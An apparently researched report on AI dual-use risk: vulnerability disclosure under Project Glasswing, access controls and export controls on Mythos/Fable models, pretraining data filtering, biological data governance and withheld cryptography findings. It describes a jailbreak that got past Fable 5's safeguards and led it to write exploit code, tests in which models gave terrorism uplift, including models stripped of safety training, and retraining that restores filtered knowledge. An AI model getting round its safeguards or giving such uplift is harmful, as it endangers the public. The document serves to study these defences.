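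| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about. The 14% in May covered only serious flaws, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but repairs had clearly not caught up. Even a patched flaw can remain dangerous until users install the update.

Of the 5,087 reports in the table, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' review, and only 1,862 went through it. So there may also have been a second queue, of as many as 4,100 flaws that reviewers had confirmed and that were waiting to be reported. Some of these were probably duplicates of flaws that other people had already reported.

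Organisations fixed flaws faster when they were repairing their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's software and suggests fixes, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. They had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with volunteers. The number of people available to check and repair code now matters more than how fast flaws are found.

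Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its deadlines. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic also promises to agree a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports.

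Shorter deadlines make sense if other people are finding the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they are. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to make repairs, and if maintainers miss it, attackers learn of an unpatched flaw. Only about one in eight reported flaws is known to be patched, so the new timetable could expose many users unless repairs speed up or Anthropic grants many extensions.

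### Doubts about the numbers

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questioned how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. In Anthropic's own figures from May, outside reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had considered serious. Both comparisons suggest reducing Claude's count of serious flaws by about 40%, which still leaves thousands.

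He also complained that the published records did not agree. In September the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Maintainers or Anthropic had withdrawn 245 others. He suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. His company sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in how people judge a rival source.

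In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. If he is right, withholding Mythos hindered attackers less than Anthropic supposed, because they could have used another model.

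Mozilla's results are evidence against him, though they compare different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, though these test a broader skill than finding flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and claims an advantage for Mythos mainly in finding the subtlest ones and exploiting them. The evidence favours Anthropic on that narrower claim, but the company controls most of it.

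### One model at two levels of access

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, less than three months after judging existing safeguards inadequate for a model of this class. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters. In a bug bounty before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

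Three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind, and noted that a US official had confirmed the order.

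The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that many could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code.

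On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass added very little risk. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others with access to the Amazon report to check. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not explained its reasoning in comparable detail. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

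Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would interrupt more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

The government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify shutting down a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The first score is a judgement of uplift, so even a dramatic jailbreak may score low on it if a weaker public model would have given the same help.

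In September Anthropic changed its restrictions again. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could now use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Help with finding flaws had contributed to a shutdown in June. Anthropic expected the change, along with other improvements, to reduce interruptions from the cybersecurity filters by about 60% per session.

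Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, keep the arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which answers more of these questions.

### Who decides whom to trust

Under this arrangement, a private company decides which organisations may use some of the strongest tools for attack and defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In early June, Anthropic gave access to 150 more, including operators of power, water and hospital systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) said that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity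 agency were reportedly among those with access. A company without access might be less secure than a competitor that has it.

OpenAI runs a similar system. It vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. In June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, after the US government asked it to limit the rollout. A defender refused by one company can apply to the other, but both are American and both have accepted the government's involvement.

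One reply to the objection is that somebody has to choose, and the developer knows the model best and can act fastest. This is persuasive for the first few weeks of an emergency but less so as a permanent arrangement, because the developer also sells the product and may prefer large customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. The IBBIS scheme for the withheld protein designs already has an expert committee and a way to contest a refusal.

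Letting a government decide who gets access brings other problems. The June order sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is trustworthy, and it cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at first, while it discussed wider access with the government. Software flaws affect everyone who runs the software, so excluding foreign maintainers also leaves their American users exposed.

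Since October, Anthropic has relied more on applications than invitations. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, and Glasswing members move to one of these, Specialized Access. An open application process is fairer to organisations without connections, provided the company applies its criteria consistently.

### Small defenders

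Small organisations are at a disadvantage even when they qualify, because the programme requires a paid account and a strong model is expensive to run over a large codebase. Unlike a bank, a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not have the money or the time.

Anthropic has responded mainly with subsidies. It offers open-source maintainers a separate route to access, scans some projects for them and pays organisations that help them sort bug reports. In August it created a $35 million credit fund to help open-source developers repair flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Partners can also build Mythos into their security products, so that their customers benefit without applying for access themselves.

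These measures do more to provide access than labour. Credits buy more use of the model but, judging by the dashboard, projects mostly need people to check reports, write reliable patches and release them. A model can draft a patch, but somebody who knows the program has to check that it does not break anything. Paying maintainers for their time would probably help more than giving them another list of flaws.

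### How long a head start lasts

The third objection is that restricting one company's model achieves little if rivals soon match it. Anthropic itself predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and its case for Glasswing depends on that prediction. A delay can still be useful if defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same ability. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that in the near term defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who could find flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

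A lead can shrink quickly, even among Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus is the cheaper line, which the company recommends for everyday work. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without safeguards, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated attacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies used different tasks, so the gap does not show how far behind OpenAI was.

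The first public model of the Mythos class came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, less than the 90 days maintainers normally had to repair a single flaw before it was made public. The safeguards on Fable 5 extended the head start by restricting public use of its hacking skills, but they would not help if another company released a similar model without such safeguards, or if a similar model were released with open weights.

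A lead of a few months was enough for large companies with their own engineers to fix many flaws. It was too short for volunteer projects, and a longer lead would have helped them only if somebody had used the time to make repairs.

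## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Anthropic can retrain Fable 5's filters or shut the model off, because users can reach it only through the company's service. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. Some developers therefore keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models. How well it works depends on whether developers can find the hazardous material without discarding too much else, and on how hard it is for someone to put it back.

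### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 resembles a language model but was trained on DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and scientists from three universities, and released it in February 2025. The training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from more than 128,000 genomes. By learning to predict the next letter, the model picked up patterns that help it estimate a mutation's effects. It distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer with more than 90% accuracy. The team published the weights, code and training data.

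According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the model's training data. In practice, this meant leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The team kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which doctors may be able to use against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

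The team then tested the effect. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of human viruses and the effects of mutations in them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when prompted to write the genomes of such viruses.

These tests show that the model is bad at human viruses, but they are weaker evidence about how much the exclusion contributed because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. They trained matching pairs of smaller models on proteins, one with viral proteins and one without. The filtered models were about as good on other proteins but worse on viral ones, and that gap generally grew with model size. Later work on both Evo 2 and these protein models found that someone with the missing data and modest resources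 can restore at least some of the lost ability.

The exclusion also makes Evo 2 a poor tool for people who study human viruses to treat them. It is broad enough to cover viruses of crops and insects that pose no direct threat to people. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess.

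### Filtering the text that a language model learns from

The team behind Evo 2 could exclude whole genomes by the type of virus. The developer of a general language model has a harder job, because hazardous passages are scattered among hundreds of millions of documents on every subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to remove these passages automatically. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

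Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on dual-use biology, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest went to a classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which selected the ones to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

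The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which contained more specialised text. When they used the classifier in the final stage, they removed only 4.96%. The classifier cleared almost half of the documents flagged in that stage, which suggests the strongest filter discards a lot of harmless science.

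To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Each question had four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

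On that version the filtered models scored at about chance, and they also did worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension and common sense. This is good evidence that filtering can be selective, although standard tests might miss subtler damage from losing so many documents.

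### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models substantially resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, so an ordinary business that adapts a filtered model is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

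The improvement is large in relative terms, but the researchers concede that the amount of training is still small, equivalent to about 0.05% of the text the models originally learned from. Anyone able to do a hundred training steps can probably do thousands. The researchers think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The public questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a genuinely dangerous collection would require more expertise.

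Filtering can itself produce such a collection, because the discarded documents are the ones most relevant to the hazardous topic. As a precaution, the researchers published their models and code but not the data they filtered out.

They also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology, much as Zhang and colleagues suggested giving plausible but false answers after their study of beginners. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

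The main limit is that a filtered model can still use information somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and supplied the relevant summary with each. The filtered models answered well. Many models can now search the web, and a filtered model with that ability could find such passages itself.

The researchers reply that a model adds little if people can find the information that easily without it. This is only partly convincing, because someone who finds a difficult paper may still need a model to explain it. Filtering probably works best for knowledge that is hard to find by searching, such as the troubleshooting advice in the Virology Capabilities Test.

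For a closed model, this limit can be an advantage. A company could train one filtered model for everybody, store the hazardous documents separately, and give the model access to them only when a vetted scientist is using it.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, does not depend on precise facts. Detailed scientific knowledge does depend on them, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents.

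### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models with and without that text. Filtering lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, removing a third of the measurable knowledge. Scores on harmless subjects, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

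The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments covered different subjects and used different filters and models. The unfiltered Anthropic model also had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so filtering could not remove much. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge, and listed that as future work.

They also found that it is hard to predict which filter will work. They tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and a large model following written instructions did best. Running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. The combination slightly raised the score for hazardous knowledge. The researchers think this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

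Several large developers, including Anthropic, had said by August 2025 that they filter their products' training data. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or whether the filter worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a product lacks the dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it.

### Grading biological data by risk

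If the main obstacle to undoing a filter is getting the right data, it matters who can get those data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five "biosecurity data levels" according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
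| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
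| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than those found in nature | Screening beforehand, in a secure computing environment |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. In *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu on The Cognitive Revolution, the host put the restricted share at an estimated 1%. In the secure environments, researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, researchers could not take away the weights of a model they had trained in the secure environment.

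The rules would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that trying to withdraw data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work that relies on them. She adds that nobody has yet generated most of the data that future biological models will need. The limit is sensible, but it means the proposal would do little to protect a filtered model such as Evo 2, because anyone who wanted to retrain it could still get data on known viruses.

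In the United States, Congress would set up an independent board of experts to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a separate body. Unlike many existing US controls on risky research, the rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

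Supporters include the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The more than 100 researchers often mentioned as backers signed only a general call for safeguards, including controls on data, after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A smaller group then worked out the levels and also made the case for them in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

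Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs data on how viruses behave, as well as their genetic sequences, before it becomes much more dangerous. But some existing models predict such behaviour from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will be wrong, and controls might have to cover far more data. The wording is also a problem, because they criticise older US rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, then define their own levels by what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from data. To fix this, they say the board should replace these phrases with lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

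### Objections to restricting data

Scientists who favour open data argue that restrictions slow useful work, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this has happened. Committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request, and researchers have called some of their decisions arbitrary. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent such delays and arbitrary decisions.

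Delays would matter most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, uses early 2020 as its example. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using it and related studies before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4, although the genome itself fits the description of level 1.

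Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a board would have had to decide before it had the evidence. One remedy would be to release data on any newly discovered human virus by default and let the board restrict it later. That would protect the early response, but the board could not recall data that people had already downloaded.

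Countries with less access to research and medicines are concerned instead about who controls the data. This concern has come up mainly in negotiations over a World Health Organization system for sharing pathogens, not in discussions of the data levels. Under that system, countries facing an outbreak would share virus samples and sequences in return for guaranteed access to vaccines and treatments. Any limit on who may use the sequences affects that bargain, and a similar problem complicated the plan to redact the bird flu papers.

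Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* accuses GISAID, a non-governmental database of virus sequences, of cutting off leading projects without justification. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, warns that relying on individual states for security would allow "arbitrary or politically motivated restrictions on legitimate science". Neither group is asking only for open data. A letter from scientists, published by the campaign group IT for Change, asks for logs of who uses pathogen databases and for the databases to be accountable to the WHO's member states.

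A board created by the US Congress would not satisfy that demand. Bloomfield and colleagues say their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, but they do not say who would settle disputes between countries. The secure environments would also be expensive. The researchers want Congress to pay to build one and suggest covering its running costs with user fees, which a laboratory in a poor country might struggle to afford.

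### What models will tell a terrorist

Filtering and data controls limit what a model knows, but once a model has hazardous knowledge, safety depends on its refusing to share it. In July 2026, the West Point counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel published a report by Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, on a test of how often models help with terrorism.

In the pilot, testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. Hadley defines uplift as how much more the model provides than a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. To estimate it, the testers ran equivalent web searches automatically, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference. A confident but wrong answer about a weapon counted as no uplift.

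Almost a third of the responses gave uplift by this measure. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned about the danger but answered. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches had found.

These figures compare one text with another, so they are weaker evidence about harm than the trials of beginners, which measured what people could do. The prompts also stated different purposes, some of them harmless, so the figures don't measure how often models help someone who openly announces an attack. But real users can ask follow-up questions, and Hadley regards the figures as lower bounds.

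The pilot found no clear divide between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Hadley gives no separate percentages for the two groups, but an average for the closed models would have meant little because the sample had only four.

The sample also included two open-weight models that complied with 89% and 100% of requests after third parties removed their safety training. These two models do not explain the overall result, because without them the share of responses giving uplift would still be at least 28%, assuming every model answered the same number of prompts.

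Filtering the training data would address only part of this problem. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, avoiding detection and running operations autonomously. A developer could remove documents about explosives, but planning is a general skill, and a model without it would be of little use.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. Hadley supports open-weight models in general, but he wants their developers to check before release whether the safeguards survive tampering, and to publish the result. He knew of no major release for which developers had done this.

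### How far behind open-weight models are

Withholding an ability from a closed model works only until open-weight models catch up, unless the makers of those models also filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months in August 2025, but relied on sources from 2024. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. By October Maiwald and colleagues were warning that open-weight models might spread dual-use abilities "a few months" after the best closed models come out.

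A lag of a few months is therefore a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though these are estimates of general ability, and the lag may be longer for a particular skill. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Moonshot published the model's weights later that month.

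For specialised biological models such as Evo 2, there may be no lag, because developers usually publish the weights of the leading models. These models are also smaller than the leading language models, so more groups can afford to train or alter them. The delay for these models depends mostly on how long the relevant data remain unavailable.

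## Weaknesses in encryption found by unreleased models

Developers can filter out only information that is already known, as the makers of Evo 2 did with the genomes of human viruses. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found previously unknown weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but did not publish the details. Anthropic did publish in full a separate set of discoveries about the newer cryptography meant to replace much of what people use now.

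### What public-key encryption protects

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret while strangers listen to everything they send. Each user has a public key anyone may see and a private key nobody else should have. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker. Most people see only the padlock in their browser, as Ben-Sasson (2026) remarks in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, but these methods protect bank logins, private messages and software updates. A calculation links the two keys. It is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractical in the other. For example, a laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no published method would let it recover them from the product within a lifetime.

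Mathematicians have not proved that the problems encryption relies on are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. A software flaw of the kind Claude Mythos finds affects one program, and a patch removes it, but a better method for solving one of these problems weakens every program that relies on that problem, however well written. Sometimes longer keys restore the protection. Otherwise, everyone has to move to a system built on a different problem.

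That move was already under way because of quantum computers. A large enough one could solve the math problems that today's public-key systems rely on, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses problems expected to be hard even for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) released the first three finished standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the systems faster but might give an attacker something to exploit.

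Organisations need to switch encryption methods well before an attack becomes practical, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and it needs three years to change its systems, any attack that becomes practical within the next 13 years will expose some of the records.

### The results Anthropic published

On 16 November Anthropic gave its lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It also showed the results to the US government. Two weeks later it published the papers with computer-checked proofs, and the panel published an assessment the same day. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to work out whether the theorem endangers anyone.

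The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains what this means for the standards. For a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, the attack takes roughly n^(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, an n of 1,024 gives 2^100 steps. Doubling n raises this only to 2^121, whereas an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

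But NIST's standards keep n at 256 and get their strength from adding more blocks instead, and the number of blocks also appears in the exponent of the number of operations the attack needs. CIRG estimates that even for the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and nobody is close to being able to carry out even those.

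The panel expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to attack real systems. It advises organisations to keep switching to the current standards, choose the highest security level they can, and design systems so that they can replace a cryptographic method quickly. It wants NIST to prioritise standards built on other kinds of mathematics. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

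According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Some security specialists objected to the announcement because useful quantum computers are years away, but that delay is also the best argument for publishing. In the terms of the earlier hospital example, the uplift ratio was 1, because the papers gave attackers no new abilities. Meanwhile, people choosing new encryption standards learned about a possible problem before most of the world had installed those standards.

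Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. It asks AI companies to report such failures routinely, including what they tried and how much effort they put in. Defenders can use a strong model's failed attacks to decide which systems to prefer, and attackers learn very little from them.

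### The findings they withheld

The public knows about the other weaknesses only from short statements and press reports. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

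Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the withheld discovery was separate from the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation may not be an independent check.

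| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Subject | The mathematics behind some post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| First outsiders known to have been told | Members of CIRG and the US government | The US government |
| Available to the public | Papers, checked proofs and an outside assessment | Statements that the weaknesses exist |
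| Effect on security today | None | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

A weakness of this kind does not necessarily let anyone read a message. Cryptographers may call a system broken when someone finds an attack that takes less computation than its designers intended, even if the attack still takes too much to carry out. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether a discovery shortens an attack from impossibly long to very long, or brings it much closer to being usable.

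### Who said what, and when

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified systems. On 2 December, it and two other US cybersecurity offices made the first official announcement, saying that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Journalists with unnamed sources reported the earlier events. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that began in the summer. Reuters reported the pauses in research and the NSA's proposed rules in an article that The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces the order in which news organisations broke the story.

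| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI companies and the administration talk privately about unexpectedly fast progress | Unnamed sources (VandeHei) |
| October | Anthropic's AI cryptography research is on hold by this month | One unnamed source (Reuters) |
| November | Google's comes almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Public documents |
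| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI recently paused possible cryptography breakthroughs | Press report |
| 2 December | US agencies announce the discoveries, and the NSA urges a faster switch to post-quantum systems | Official statements |
| 3 December | NIST and the NCSC comment | Official statements |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Press report |
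| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that each found weaknesses | Company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the NSA's proposed rules and the pause at Google | Two unnamed sources |

The proposals would require some people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances before doing sensitive cryptography work. They would also limit commercial use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the government intends these as formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

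Some later accounts make stronger claims than the earlier reporting. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA "has already shut down" the companies' research. But Reuters' sources described pauses at the agency's request, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. The difference matters because a company can end a voluntary pause when it likes. Neither the NSA nor the companies have officially confirmed the pauses. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing models for cryptographic abilities before release and did not mention a pause.

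VandeHei's sources also give the clearest account of how serious the findings are. They said the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies' statement neither confirms nor contradicts this. VandeHei adds that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

### What the warning gave away

The general idea was public by September, when Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" and that AI might break it. The December statements turned that possibility into a known fact. Bostrom's example of the same idea hazard is a developer who learns that somebody has already built the bomb. Such news can change whether a search is worth paying for. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival laboratory thinks a search has a 2% chance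 of success and values success at ten times the cost. The expected return is a fifth of the cost, so the laboratory spends its money elsewhere. If it hears that two companies have succeeded and raises its estimate to 30%, the expected return is three times the cost.

The statements also created an attention hazard. Officials and companies wanted to reassure the public, but each reassurance helped attackers rule out some places to look. The companies withheld the dates of discovery, which made it harder for a rival to work out how strong a model must be to find the weaknesses.

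Most criminals gained nothing from this, because they have no model comparable to the unreleased ones and would not know how to use the hint. The warning was most useful to organisations in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", here meaning those that had nearly equivalent models and good mathematicians but had not yet made a serious attempt.

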